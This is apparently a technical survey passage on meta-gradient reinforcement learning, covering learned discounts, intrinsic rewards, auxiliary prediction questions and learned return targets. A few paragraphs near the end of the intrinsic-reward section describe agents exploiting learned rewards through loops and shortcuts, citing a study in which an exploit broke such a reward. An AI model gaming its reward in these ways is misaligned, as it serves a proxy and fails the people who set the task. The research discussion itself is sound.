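An outer loss that bootstraps needs a value function for the outer discount, but the agent's value function is usually trained with the inner one. In the row of five rooms, suppose the inner discount is 0.5 and the outer discount is 0.9. Under the outer discount, walking is worth 3 × 0.9³ = 2.19, while the coin is worth 1. The robot's value function, trained with 0.5, predicts 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 for the second room. An outer loss that uses this prediction gives walking a value of 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, less than the coin. The outer loop then lowers γ instead of raising it, and the lower γ makes the next estimate worse.

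*Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre, 2022) fixed this by adding a second value output trained with the outer discount. The test was a toy problem in which the first action affects a delayed reward, with an outer discount of 1 and γ starting at 0.95. Standard and bootstrapped meta-gradients both solved the problem with the second output, but without it they failed to raise γ and the agents learned the short-sighted policy.

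In the game Snake, where γ started at 0.8, agents reached the maximum return with or without the fix, but they learned faster with it. Bonnet and colleagues chose low starting discounts to make the bias easy to see, so the size of the effect in a well-tuned agent is less certain.

### How a bootstrapped meta-gradient works

Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, extended bootstrapping from value functions to update rules, which learn from where they would later take the agent. Each outer step has four parts:

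1. Run K updates with the current η, and keep the record needed to differentiate through them. The agent is now at θ_K.
2. Run another L − 1 updates with the same learned rule, then take one gradient step on the fixed outer loss J. The result is the target, θ̃.
3. Freeze the target, so that the outer loop treats it as a constant and does not differentiate through the L updates that produced it.
4. Measure the distance μ between the target and θ_K, and adjust η to reduce it:

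η ← η − β ∇η μ(θ̃, θ_K(η))

The outer loop adjusts the rule so that K updates take the agent closer to where it would otherwise have been after K + L updates. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) describes the effect as reaching the target policy in fewer updates.

The standard meta-gradient is the special case where L = 1, the target is θ_K − ½∇J(θ_K), and μ is the squared distance between parameters. The gradient of μ with respect to η is then (dθ_K/dη)ᵀ∇J(θ_K), the formula from the first section.

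The choice of distance matters because equal changes in parameters can have very different effects on behaviour. Adding 0.4 to the robot's log-odds of walking raises the probability of walking from 50% to 60%, or from 99% to only 99.3%. The squared distance between the parameters is the same in both cases, but the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, is about 30 times larger in the first. Flennerhag and colleagues mostly used the KL divergence between the target's policy and the agent's.

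### What the guarantee covers

Flennerhag and colleagues prove a result about a single outer step. Write g for ∇J(θ_K) and G for (dθ_K/dη)(dθ_K/dη)ᵀ, so that −Gg is the downhill direction in which a small change to η can move θ_K. The outer step changes the outer loss by approximately

(β/α) [μ(θ̃, θ_K − αGg) − μ(θ̃, θ_K)]

If a small downhill move brings the agent closer to the target, the bracket is negative and the outer loss falls. A more distant target can produce a larger improvement but is more likely to lie in a direction that isn't downhill. With squared distance and a suitably scaled downhill target, the bootstrapped step reduces the outer loss at least as much as a standard meta-gradient step.

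The result assumes no noise, small enough values for both step sizes, and a μ that is differentiable and convex with a minimum of zero. It covers only the loss at θ_K, immediately after the K updates, so it does not guarantee improvement over the rest of the agent's lifetime. It also does not guarantee that a target built from L − 1 learned updates lies downhill. The claim that bootstrapping fixes short-sightedness therefore depends on experiments.

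### The grid world

The first experiment used a 5 × 5 grid with two coloured squares, one with a reward of +1 and the other −1. The rewards swapped every 100,000 steps, and every move that reached neither square gave a reward of −0.04. The agent had no memory, so it had to explore again after each swap. A small network used recent rewards to set the weight of the agent's entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour. The outer loop trained that network while the agent learned.

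Over 50 runs, standard and bootstrapped meta-gradients could both beat the best fixed weight, but the standard version did so only if the outer loss also included a fixed entropy bonus. Without one, the policy became steadily less random until the agent could no longer adapt to a swap. Differentiating through more updates gave no clear benefit.

The bootstrapped version kept exploring without that help when K was 1 and L was 7. It also outperformed a standard meta-gradient that differentiated through eight updates. Eight updates cover only 128 steps, far less than the time between swaps, so a swap usually fell outside the horizon of both versions. The difference must therefore come partly from the form of the outer objective, not just the length of its horizon. The horizon still mattered, since bootstrapping with L = 1 was also short-sighted, and a very long horizon made the agent slow to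 adapt.

The target has to end with a single step on the fixed outer loss. When Flennerhag and colleagues used the learned rule for all L updates instead, the outer loop reinforced its own choices, raised the entropy weight to its maximum and ruined performance. As with the outer discount, a person has to supply something that the outer loop cannot change. That final step also carries errors in the outer loss, such as the wrong value function, into the target.

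Matching policies also makes it possible to tune settings that never appear in the agent's loss. In the same grid world, Flennerhag and colleagues learned how often a value-based agent should act at random, without differentiating through its updates. The agent clearly outperformed one with the best fixed rate of random actions.

### Atari

For Atari, Flennerhag and colleagues changed only how STACX computed the meta-gradient. They tested it in the same way as the original STACX, and the scores are again medians over the games.

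| Outer objective | L | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard meta-gradient (STACX) | – | about 350% |
| Match the target's policy | 1 | about 500% |
| Match its policy and values | 1 | about 520% |
| Match its policy and values | 4 | about 610% |

The result was a record for agents that do not learn a model of the game, though it was below MuZero's score. The comparison at L = 1 is especially well controlled because both agents used the same data and the same gradient of the outer loss. For L = 4, the researchers also lowered the limit on gradient size and used extra recorded experience to build the target. Giving the L = 1 agent as much extra experience lowered its scores, so the additional data do not explain the gain.

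Flennerhag and colleagues attribute only about 30% of the improvement to looking further ahead. They attribute roughly 45% to building the target with RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step, and 25% to the choice of distance. Even with the longer horizon, the target was only four updates ahead, and their batch sizes imply roughly 400,000 updates per run.

Extending the horizon with L took less compute than extending it with K. For a total of four updates, the bootstrapped agent with K = 1 ran about twice as fast as the standard one. Differentiating through two updates generally lowered scores, but those agents also trained on more old experience, which could be the cause.

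Delayed rewards remained difficult. Bonnet and colleagues note that the bootstrapped agent scored below human level on Bowling, Solaris and Skiing. They suggest that correcting the outer value function might help, but they had not tested this on Atari.

### The objective that the outer loop follows

In the Atari experiment, the score the researchers cared about and the fixed loss J were the same in every row of the table, but changing the target, the distance and the horizon produced very different agents. Describing an outer objective as "return" or "game score" is therefore incomplete, because what the outer loop optimizes also depends on how many updates it looks ahead, which value function it uses for scoring, and whether it accounts for changes in the data.

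A learned inner objective can therefore reflect how the outer loop scored the rule more than what the task requires, as the loss of exploration in the grid world showed.

Later methods handle the horizon in different ways. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (Orra, Choudhary and Thakur, 2026) uses a meta-gradient designed to credit delayed effects on trading performance. Some learned rules take the agent's remaining lifetime as an input. The outer loop that produced DiscoRL, a set of rules from 2025, differentiated through 20 updates at a time.

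## Learned intrinsic rewards

An outer loop can learn the reward itself, as well as settings such as the discount or entropy bonus, which only change how an agent learns from a given reward. The extrinsic reward is set by the designer and defines the task. An intrinsic reward is produced inside the learning system, and the agent learns either from it alone or from the sum of the two. The outer loop evaluates the result by the extrinsic reward only. The intrinsic reward may therefore encourage behavior the designer never specified, such as drinking water or visiting unfamiliar squares, as long as it increases the total extrinsic reward.

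### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the choice of reward as an optimisation problem. Their model was evolution, which selects animals for reproductive success but gives them hunger, thirst and curiosity. Take an agent A, a set R of reward functions it could learn from, and a distribution P over environments. Let F(h) be the designer's score for h, the history of one whole lifetime. The optimal reward function is

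r* = argmax_{r∈R} E[F(h)], with M ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩

where ⟨A(r), M⟩ stands for agent A learning from reward r in environment M. If R includes the designer's own reward, r* can't do worse than it on average. That guarantee covers only the same agent, the same length of lifetime and the same mix of environments.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, conjectured that giving an agent a different reward from the designer's helps because agents have limits. An agent with unlimited planning, memory and time could find the best behaviour from the designer's reward alone.

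Suppose the robot in the three rooms looks only one step ahead. In the first room, it gets a reward of 1 for taking the coin and 0 for walking to the second room, so it takes the coin. If we add an intrinsic reward of 1.5 for entering the second room, it walks there instead. The reward of 3 is then one step away, so it walks on. Its extrinsic return rises from 1 to 3, although the designer attaches no value to the second room.

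### Hunger and thirst

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues placed an agent on a 6 × 6 grid divided by barriers into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water is in another, and their locations change from one lifetime to the next. The score rises by one for every step on which the agent isn't hungry. Eating removes hunger for only one step, so a good agent eats as often as it can. Drinking adds nothing to the score, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. After it drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step.

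The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a value prediction for every action in every state, and it lived for 75,000 steps. A reward function here is just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such functions, giving each one its best learning rate and exploration rate from a coarse grid. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
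| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry almost all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers the reward by 0.04 per step. Every reward function that beat the best one based on food alone also penalised thirst.

A Q-learner rewarded only for eating would eventually learn to drink, because drinking leads to food. But bootstrapping passes the effect of a meal back one prediction at a time, along the whole path between the two corners. This takes up part of the agent's finite lifetime, whereas the thirst penalty takes effect immediately.

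The penalty also had to be the right size. The score peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value beat the food-based rewards. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more often than the best one did, but they rewarded this so heavily that the agent didn't eat enough.

In a second experiment, the food was in boxes and appeared only in the second half of each lifetime. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalised hunger less while a box was half open. Agents that learned from it practised opening boxes for 10,000 steps before any food appeared, when this could not raise their score. As a result, they could already open the boxes when the food appeared.

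### Limits on planning and memory

Sorg and colleagues varied how many steps ahead, d, the agent plans. Their agent, a bird, searches three corridors for a worm. When it eats the worm, another appears in one of the other two corridors. The agent learns a model of the grid and uses it to plan. The reward functions they tested combine a reward for eating with a novelty bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state.

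At d = 0, the agent acts at random whatever its reward. At d = 8 or more, it can always plan a path to the worm, and no other reward improved on the designer's. At depths in between, the novelty bonus helped a lot, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning.

They then gave the agent unlimited planning but hid the worm until the agent stood on it. The agent had no memory of which corridors it had just checked. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for eating ate about 1 worm, one that moved randomly ate 61, and one with the best reward function ate 409 (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*). The agent rewarded only for eating usually got stuck because its model predicted food in places where it had eaten before.

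The best reward function gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating only 0.147. The high novelty weight compensates, though only partly, for the agent's lack of memory, and doesn't mean that the designer cared mainly about variety. An agent that kept track of the corridors it had searched ate about 50% more worms than the one rewarded for novelty.

### Learning the reward by gradient

Exhaustive search can't handle a reward function with thousands of parameters. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, replaced it with a meta-gradient. Their method, LIRPG, trains a network whose output r_η(s, a) lies between −1 and 1. It adds λ times this output to the extrinsic reward and alternates two gradient steps. The policy first follows the combined return:

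θ′ = θ + α G^(ex+in) ∇θ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The reward network then follows the meta-gradient (∂θ′/∂η)ᵀ ∇J^ex(θ′), where J^ex is the extrinsic return of the updated policy.

The extrinsic part of the combined return doesn't depend on η, so only the intrinsic part contributes to the first factor:

∂θ′/∂η = αλ ∇θ log π(aₜ|sₜ) (Σ_{i≥t} γ^(i−t) ∇η r_η(sᵢ, aᵢ))ᵀ

For the half-and-half robot with a discount of 0.9, the extrinsic policy gradient again favours walking, so the meta-gradient is positive for the intrinsic reward for walking and negative for the intrinsic reward for taking the coin. The outer loop keeps pushing these two rewards towards 1 and −1, the limits of the network's output. With λ = 1, the robot's total reward for taking a coin would then be 0, although the coin is worth 1 to the designer. Like the learned discount, the learned reward reflects what would make the next policy update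 most useful, not what outcomes are worth.

Like the agents that tuned γ, LIRPG differentiates through only one policy update. To save data, it reuses the same episode to update both the policy and the intrinsic reward, and reweights the actions to allow for the change in policy.

LIRPG beat the same agent without it on all 15 Atari games, and by more than 10% on nine of them. The comparison somewhat favors LIRPG because Zheng and colleagues searched over two extra settings for each game and reported the best results, while the baseline kept its defaults. They also chose games that left the baseline room to improve. On Space Invaders and Asterix, LIRPG did not beat a constant bonus for staying alive.

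The researchers then tested LIRPG on five simulated robot tasks from the MuJoCo benchmark, this time without tuning for individual tasks. They delivered the extrinsic reward only once every 20 steps. LIRPG improved the results on four tasks and worsened them on the fifth, which uses a four-legged robot called Ant.

They also trained the policy on the learned reward alone. It did about as well as with both rewards on three of the five tasks, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. A constant bonus could not have produced these results, because it contains no information about moving forward. But the reward network was still trained on the extrinsic reward and kept changing throughout the run. The test therefore shows that a learned reward can teach the task to the agent it was trained alongside, but not that a finished reward function can train a new one.

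The experiments also did not establish what the networks rewarded. In the Atari games, though, the reward for a given action varied with the situation, so the network had learned more than a fixed preference for certain actions. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) simplified the update so that it no longer requires the gradient of the policy and can be used with other kinds of agent.

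### One reward function for many lifetimes

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, returned to the original problem, in which one reward function has to train many new agents. Each lifetime begins with a fresh policy and a new task from a fixed family. The agent learns only from the intrinsic reward. A recurrent network computes this reward from the history of the whole lifetime, including past extrinsic rewards. The outer objective is the expected lifetime return,

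J(η) = E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ₊₁]

where r is the extrinsic reward and the sum runs over every episode in the lifetime.

A lifetime can involve thousands of updates, so the researchers truncated the meta-gradient after five. To look further ahead, they trained a second recurrent network, the lifetime value function V, to predict the extrinsic return over the rest of the lifetime. The outer loop then scores an action by

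G = Σ_{k<n} γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ₊₁ + γⁿ V(τₜ₊ₙ)

where τ is the history so far. Because V depends on the history, its prediction can rise when the agent discovers something useful, even in an episode that ends badly. The outer loop can therefore credit a visit in the first episode with rewards that arrive dozens of episodes later. What truncation still leaves out is the effect of the reward function on the policy through updates more than five steps back.

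Zheng and colleagues designed four families of grid-world tasks.

In the Empty Rooms environment, an invisible goal stays in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. Plots of the learned reward across the grid show that it favoured unvisited squares until the agent found the goal, and then favoured going to the goal. Two hand-designed curiosity rewards kept rewarding exploration after the agent had found the goal, which interfered with returning to it.

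In **Random ABC**, an episode ends when the agent reaches one of three objects. In each lifetime, A is worth a random amount between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. For a lifetime where A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1, the researchers added up the learned reward along paths to each object. The total was highest for A in the first episode, for whichever of A and C remained untried in the second, and for A again from the third. Paths to B always had a negative total.

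For a single episode, A is a worse choice than C because its average value is 0 and C's is 0.25. But the better of the two is worth about 0.40 on average, so over 50 episodes, trying both and keeping the better one yields about 19, while always choosing C yields 12.5. Replacing lifetime return with episode return in the outer objective worsened the results on this family and on the two that follow.

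In **Key-Box**, the three objects become boxes that the agent can open only with a key. The key itself gives no extrinsic reward. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box, whereas agents trained on the learned reward explored almost optimally. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the learned reward function captured the need for the key. They infer this from the learning curves and do not plot the learned reward for picking up the key.

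**Non-stationary ABC.** A and C are worth 1 and −1, and swap values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward for the object the agent currently preferred turned negative, although the object was still worth 1. The policy became more random, and the agent adapted quickly once the values changed.

In all four families, performance fell when the reward network received only the current step instead of the history.

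### New actions and a new learning algorithm

The researchers used Random ABC to test whether a learned reward function could train agents that differed from those used to learn it. In one test, they reversed the movement actions, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down. In another, they added four diagonal moves. In a third, they trained the new agents with Q-learning instead of the actor-critic method. The learned reward remained useful in all three tests. It depends on the states the agent reaches, not the actions it takes to reach them, so a new agent can learn its own way to reach those states.

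The learned reward was compared with two methods that transfer a policy. MAML learns starting weights from which a policy can adapt in a few updates, and RL² is the recurrent agent from the first section. Under the original conditions, both performed well from the first episodes because they started with policies that could already move around the grid. RL² did better overall than the learned reward, which has to train a policy from scratch, but the two reached similar final performance, and MAML's was lower.

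Both policy methods did poorly when the actions were reversed, because their weights encoded the old mapping from actions to movements. They couldn't be compared on diagonal moves or Q-learning, since a trained policy has no outputs for new actions and doesn't carry over to a different learning algorithm.

These results, which Zheng and colleagues describe as generalisation to changed dynamics, come from tests in which only the effects of the actions changed. The objects, their range of values and the length of a lifetime stayed the same, so the same things were still worth seeking.

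Sorg and colleagues had earlier moved reward functions between two environments. In one, the agent couldn't locate itself inside a dark room, and in the other, a fan blew it off course. The agent's model could represent neither effect. The best reward function in each environment penalised places where the model made errors, so the agent took a longer route. When the researchers swapped the two reward functions, the agent in the windy environment averaged 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0806 using the reward found there and 0.0335 using the designer's. The swap did not reduce performance in the dark room. The reward functions transferred because the agent had the same weakness in both environments.

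### When a means stops leading to the goal

The water, the half-open boxes and the unvisited squares mattered only because they helped the agent raise its score. Once the outer loop has put them into the reward, the agent earns reward for them directly, whether or not they still raise the score. This speeds up learning as long as they do. If the boxes in Key-Box opened without a key, a reward for collecting the key would make every new agent take an unnecessary detour. If A and C stopped swapping, the reward function might keep penalizing the better object every 250 episodes. Zheng and colleagues tested neither change, so their transfer results show when a learned reward helps but not how much it can hurt performance.

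Making the agent more capable can also break the connection. Suppose the robot that looks one step ahead and earns 1.5 for entering the second room also has a door back to the first room. It ignores the door because the reward of 3 is within reach. With unlimited foresight and a discount of 0.9, the same robot would get 1.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.2 for walking on to the third room, but 1.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 7.9, for going back and forth forever, so it would never collect the 3. Sorg and colleagues did not run into this problem because they searched for a new reward function at every planning depth.

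A shaping reward prevents such loops. It adds reward for entering the second room and subtracts it for leaving, so a round trip yields no net reward and the optimal policy stays the same. Singh and colleagues point out that this property is also a limitation. The bird without a memory needs to keep exploring for its entire life, and a reward that leaves the optimal policy unchanged can't make it do so. The learned reward in Empty Rooms suggests another way to prevent loops, by making the reward depend on history so that it stops once exploration is no longer needed.

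*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) examines the failure more directly. It tests an intrinsic reward selected by evolutionary search, first on one held-out task and then against an exploit that was absent during selection. As the title indicates, the exploit broke the reward. Earlier studies had tested learned rewards on new agents, dynamics or benchmarks, but according to the paper, no known earlier study had paired a transfer test with a tampering test in this way under public pre-registration. Failures of this kind motivate the argument that mixing means and ends in a reward causes misalignment.

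### Reward programs written by language models

The outer loop can also search over rewards written as short programs, which people can read. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) did this with an evolutionary algorithm. Language models now write many of the candidates. In *EvoNav* (2026), a model writes Python reward functions for robot navigation and revises them using the training results. *R²E* (2026) generates 16 candidates in each of five rounds. In *InterEvolve* (2026), which deals with humanoid robots that move and handle objects, a language model changes the structure of the program and a numerical optimiser tunes its constants. The language model's weights stay fixed, so it can learn from earlier attempts only through its prompt.

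Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, train the model that proposes the rewards as well. It is small, with half a billion parameters, and it writes arithmetic expressions over a few fixed signals. For agents that carry out household or science tasks in text, g₁ is 1 if the agent completes the task. The signals g₂, g₃ and g₄ are average scores, under simple rules, for its steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. Each expression φ trains its own copy of a larger language model. That copy's success rate v(φ) on validation tasks then serves as the reward for the proposer, whose weights ψ follow the policy gradient

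E[v(φ) ∇ψ log πψ(φ)]

A complete training run thus counts as a single action. As with evolution strategies, the outer loop does not need to truncate, but every score requires a training run. A search for one expression took between 40 and 128 runs.

The table gives success rates in percent. The held-out columns give results on types of task that the agents did not train on.

| Reward | ALFWorld (household), familiar | ALFWorld, held-out | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, held-out |
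|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 76.6 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 10.9 |
| Equal average of the four signals | 88.1 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 18.0 |
| Hand-designed step rewards (RLVMR) | 89.1 | 56.3 | 46.9 | 26.5 |
| One discovered expression | 91.0 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 30.1 |
| A sequence of discovered expressions | 91.8 | 76.4 | 98.2 | 31.3 |

The single expression's lead over the hand-designed reward is within the margin of error on familiar tasks but exceeds it on held-out tasks. The last row shows why familiar tasks are a poor basis for judging a reward. In ScienceWorld, switching expressions during training raised success on familiar tasks from 47.7% to 98.2% but made almost no difference on held-out task types.

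On mathematics problems, auxiliary rewards with the wrong weights can lower accuracy. When the researchers averaged correctness with signals for formatting, step markers and a loose match to the answer, accuracy rose by up to 3.9 points on the easier GSM8K problems but fell by up to 4.2 on the harder MATH problems. A discovered expression improved accuracy on both. When the researchers made the formatting score misleading by reversing its sign, the proposer learned to give it a negative weight.

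Training the proposer contributed to these gains. With the same search budget on GSM8K, final accuracy was 79.2% with the trained proposer, 77.2% with a fixed GPT-4o proposer and 76.5% with random search. Rewarding only correct answers gave 75.8%.

A reader can check such an expression in seconds, which is not possible with a reward network. Some faults are plain to see. One early candidate made every successful attempt earn zero or less, and the agent that trained on it completed no validation tasks. Working expressions are harder to interpret. One of them was

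g₁ + g₂ · g₃/2 − g₄/3

which deducts reward for good steps near the end of an attempt. It looks like a finding about how to reward late steps. But it scored 0.859 in one trial and 0.898 in another, while an expression with a positive weight on g₄ scored 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879. Cheng and colleagues accept that their scores separate failing programs from working ones more sharply than they rank the working ones. The minus sign may be an accident of the search.

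## Learned auxiliary predictions and learned return targets

An outer loop can leave the reward unchanged and learn additional predictions for the agent to make, or learn the target used to train its value function and policy. Two papers with several authors in common used these approaches in 2019 and 2020. Both methods learn much more than a discount factor but keep a large part of a standard actor-critic algorithm.

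### General value functions

A general value function (GVF) predicts the discounted sum of any signal, not only reward. Its definition has three parts: the signal, called the cumulant c, a discount γ that can vary from state to state, and the policy π that produces the experience. The prediction for a state s is

y(s) = E_π[c₁ + γ₁c₂ + γ₁γ₂c₃ + …]

where c₁ arrives on the next step. In the three rooms, let the cumulant be 1 when the robot enters the third room and 0 otherwise, with a discount of 0.9. For the half-and-half robot, the correct predictions are 1 in the second room and 0.45 in the first. If the robot learns to walk every time, the first-room value rises to 0.9, because the prediction depends on the policy. With reward as the cumulant, the GVF is the ordinary value function.

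Temporal-difference learning works for GVFs without modification, so one agent can learn many of them from the same experience. They can serve as auxiliary tasks, since features that help predict arrival in the third room may also help the robot decide whether to walk. Researchers used to choose the cumulants by hand, though it is hard to know in advance which ones will suit a task. One popular choice, pixel control, uses changes in brightness in patches of the screen. STACX tuned the discounts and loss weights of its auxiliary heads, but every head still predicted the game's own reward.

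### The question network and the answer network

In *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019) let the outer loop choose the cumulants. Their agent has two networks. In the main network, an encoder turns recent observations into features, and the policy, the value estimate and the GVF predictions (the "answers") are all linear functions of those features. The question network takes the next few observations and outputs a cumulant for each question, and in the Atari experiments it also outputs the discounts. It can wait for those observations because the agent uses the questions only for training, not for choosing actions. Every question uses the agent's current policy.

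Each inner update follows two losses:

θ ← θ − α∇θ L_RL(θ) − α∇θ L_ans(θ; η)

L_RL is the usual actor-critic loss, and L_ans is the squared error of the answers. After several updates, the outer loop adds up L_RL over the successive versions of the agent and adjusts the question network's weights η to reduce the sum.

The weights η affect L_RL only through the encoder. A change in a question changes the target for its answer, the answer's error then changes the encoder, and the new features change the policy and value estimates. For a single update, Veeriah and colleagues derive an approximate meta-gradient. With φ for the encoder's parameters, u for a cumulant and y for its answer, it has the form

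dL_RL/dη ≈ α (∂u/∂η) [∇φ y · ∇φ L_RL]

If the encoder change that raises the answer also lowers the main loss, the bracket is negative and the outer loop raises the cumulant.

Suppose the robot has one feature for the first room, x, which starts at 0. The log-odds of walking equal x, and the answer to some question is 2x. A positive cumulant pulls the answer up, which raises x and makes walking more likely. Walking improves the return, so the outer loop raises the cumulant. If the answer's starting weight had been −2 instead of 2, the outer loop would have lowered the cumulant, even though the rooms are the same. At least with such a short window, a discovered cumulant can therefore reflect the arbitrary starting weights of the answers as well as the environment.

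### Features trained by the questions alone

In the strictest test, only the errors in the answers trained the encoder, and reward trained only the linear policy and value outputs on top of it. Veeriah and colleagues ran this test in two simple worlds, a four-room grid in which the agent had to collect two objects in the right order and a continuous plane called Puddleworld. Agents with discovered questions reached optimal policies in both, while agents that predicted the next reward or answered fixed random questions ended up with notably worse policies.

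The discovered questions beat pixel control, reward prediction and random questions on all six Atari games. On Gravitar and Frostbite, they also beat a standard IMPALA agent that had trained its encoder on the main task for 200 million frames. But training the encoder directly on the main task was generally faster.

The length of the meta-gradient window had a large effect. In the four-room grid, the agent learned nothing useful when the outer loop differentiated through only one or two updates. Results generally improved up to 25 updates but were worse at 50, which the researchers tentatively attribute to noise. Two questions were too few for good features, and 128 slowed learning.

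One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers (2019) suggested that the outer loop might just be minimising the main loss indirectly, in which case the questions would give the encoder nothing that ordinary training could not. This is plausible because the formula above favours questions whose errors change the encoder in the same direction as the main loss would. If the explanation were right, discovered questions should never beat direct training. The results on Gravitar and Frostbite count against it, as do experiments in which both losses trained the encoder.

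Those joint experiments covered all 57 Atari games. Veeriah and colleagues examined the ten games where pixel control had helped most. Compared with IMPALA, the discovered questions brought large gains on six, small gains on two and losses on two. They also outperformed pixel control on these ten games, although the selection favoured pixel control. But these were the games where auxiliary tasks were most likely to help, and none of the auxiliary methods beat IMPALA on all 57.

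In 2026, Orra and colleagues applied the same design to stock trading, with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, as the main learner. They trained on prices up to the end of 2023 and tested on the following 15 months. On the Dow Jones stocks, discovered questions raised the mean annual return from 15.7% with plain PPO to 21.8%, while the best agent with hand-designed auxiliary tasks earned 18.2%. On British, Indian and Taiwanese stocks, the gain over plain PPO was between 4.8 and 8.8 percentage points. Lengthening the window again helped up to a point. Total return over the test period rose from about 14% for one update to 28% for 20, then fell to 23% for 50. The researchers did not try random questions, so part of the gain could come from having extra predictions of any kind. A single 15-month period is also weak evidence for a trading method.

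### What the questions were about

Veeriah and colleagues measured how well agents performed with the discovered questions but did not analyse what any of the questions predicted. They also did not test whether a finished set of questions could help a new agent, although a reviewer had asked for this test.

Accuracy would be a poor guide to which predictions are worth learning. *What's a Good Prediction?* (2020) compares two predictions of a touch signal. The one that only tracked the signal had lower measured error than the one that anticipated it. An inaccurate prediction may also be useful if learning it improves the shared features.

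Some researchers have made discovered predictions easier to interpret by restricting their form. *Auxiliary task discovery through generate-and-test* (2022) describes a method that generates random locations as subgoals, has the agent learn to reach them, and keeps the useful ones, which can then be plotted on a map. These subgoals helped more than fixed random ones, but the agent learned more slowly than with hallway subgoals chosen by hand.

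*Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels* (Nath, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2023) kept the meta-gradient but made each cumulant depend on a single "slot", a set of features that tends to capture one object in the image. A separate loss trains the slots to reconstruct the image, because the researchers found that the reinforcement learning loss alone does not pick out objects efficiently. An observer can therefore see which object a cumulant concerns, but a learned network still determines which property of that object it tracks.

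Kearney, Günther and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Useful Predictions by Meta-gradient Descent to Improve Decision-making*, used a much simpler form. Their agent tends a field in a world with two hidden seasons. Watering earns a reward of 1 in a drought, and not watering earns 1 in a monsoon. The agent cannot see the season, only the results of its actions. Without predictions, it did no better than chance. Two GVFs chosen by experts, which estimate how long until watering will work or fail, made its policy nearly optimal, and two discovered GVFs did about as well. Each discovered cumulant is a weighted sum of the observations, squashed to lie between 0 and 1, so a reader could inspect it directly. But Kearney and colleagues report only the agents' performance, not the learned weights, so it is unclear whether the outer loop rediscovered the experts' predictions or found different ones.

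### A network that outputs the return

In all these agents, the policy still learns from an ordinary return. Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, replaced that return with the output of a neural network. They called the method FRODO, for Flexible Reinforcement Objective Discovered Online. The network gη takes a stretch of experience τ and outputs one number for each step, which serves as the target for both the value function and the policy:

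Δθ ∝ (gη(τ) − V(s)) [∇θ log π(a|s) + b∇θV(s)] + e∇θH(π)

where b weights the value update and e weights the bonus for entropy H.

The network is recurrent and processes the experience backwards, so at each step it combines information from later steps with the reward, the discount and the agent's prediction for the next state. It could therefore compute the λ-return, which needs only those inputs and the λ-return of the following step, but it could also compute many functions that have no name.

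The outer loss is a standard actor-critic loss with a standard return, evaluated on new experience after five inner updates. Both loops run during a single lifetime on a single task, as with the agents that tuned γ and λ. The outer loop evaluates the agent trained with the learned target, but it does not require the target to resemble a return.

As in the quadratic example, the best target for a short window can be far too high. Suppose the robot's prediction for the second room starts at 0, and each update moves it a tenth of the remaining distance to the target. The correct value is 3, but an outer loop that scored only the prediction after five updates would produce a target of 7.3.

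For their Atari experiments, Xu and colleagues added a consistency loss that works against such targets:

c · [r + γg′ − g]²

Here g is the learned target for one step, g′ is the target for the next step, and c is a weight. The outer loop treats r + γg′ as a constant and adjusts g towards it. In the second room, where a reward of 3 ends the episode, the consistent target is 3. *Meta-Policy Gradients* points out that FRODO's targets do not have to satisfy g = r + γg′, although nearly all hand-written value targets do. In the Atari agent, the researchers encouraged this consistency directly instead of leaving the outer loop to discover it.

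### Bootstrapping, changing rewards and stale data

Xu and colleagues used the game Catch to test whether the outer loop could discover bootstrapping. A pellet falls from the top of a grid, and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom row, receiving a reward of 1 for catching the pellet and −1 for missing it. The target network received only three steps of experience at a time, while the outer loss used the full return. Looking three steps ahead isn't enough to play perfectly, so the target must use the agent's predictions for information about later steps. The agent learned to catch every pellet, which shows that the network had learned to use those predictions. The researchers had supplied the next state's value as an input, so the network did not have to invent the predictions themselves.

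In the second problem, the agent predicted the outcome of a random walk along five states. The reward for leaving on the right was always 1, but the reward for leaving on the left switched between 0 and −1 every 960 steps, so the correct value of the middle state, without discounting, switched between 0.5 and 0. FRODO's average error was lower than that of ordinary temporal-difference learning with any of six values of λ, because its predictions recovered faster after each switch. The ordinary learners used FRODO's inner learning rate, so tuning the rate for them might have narrowed the gap.

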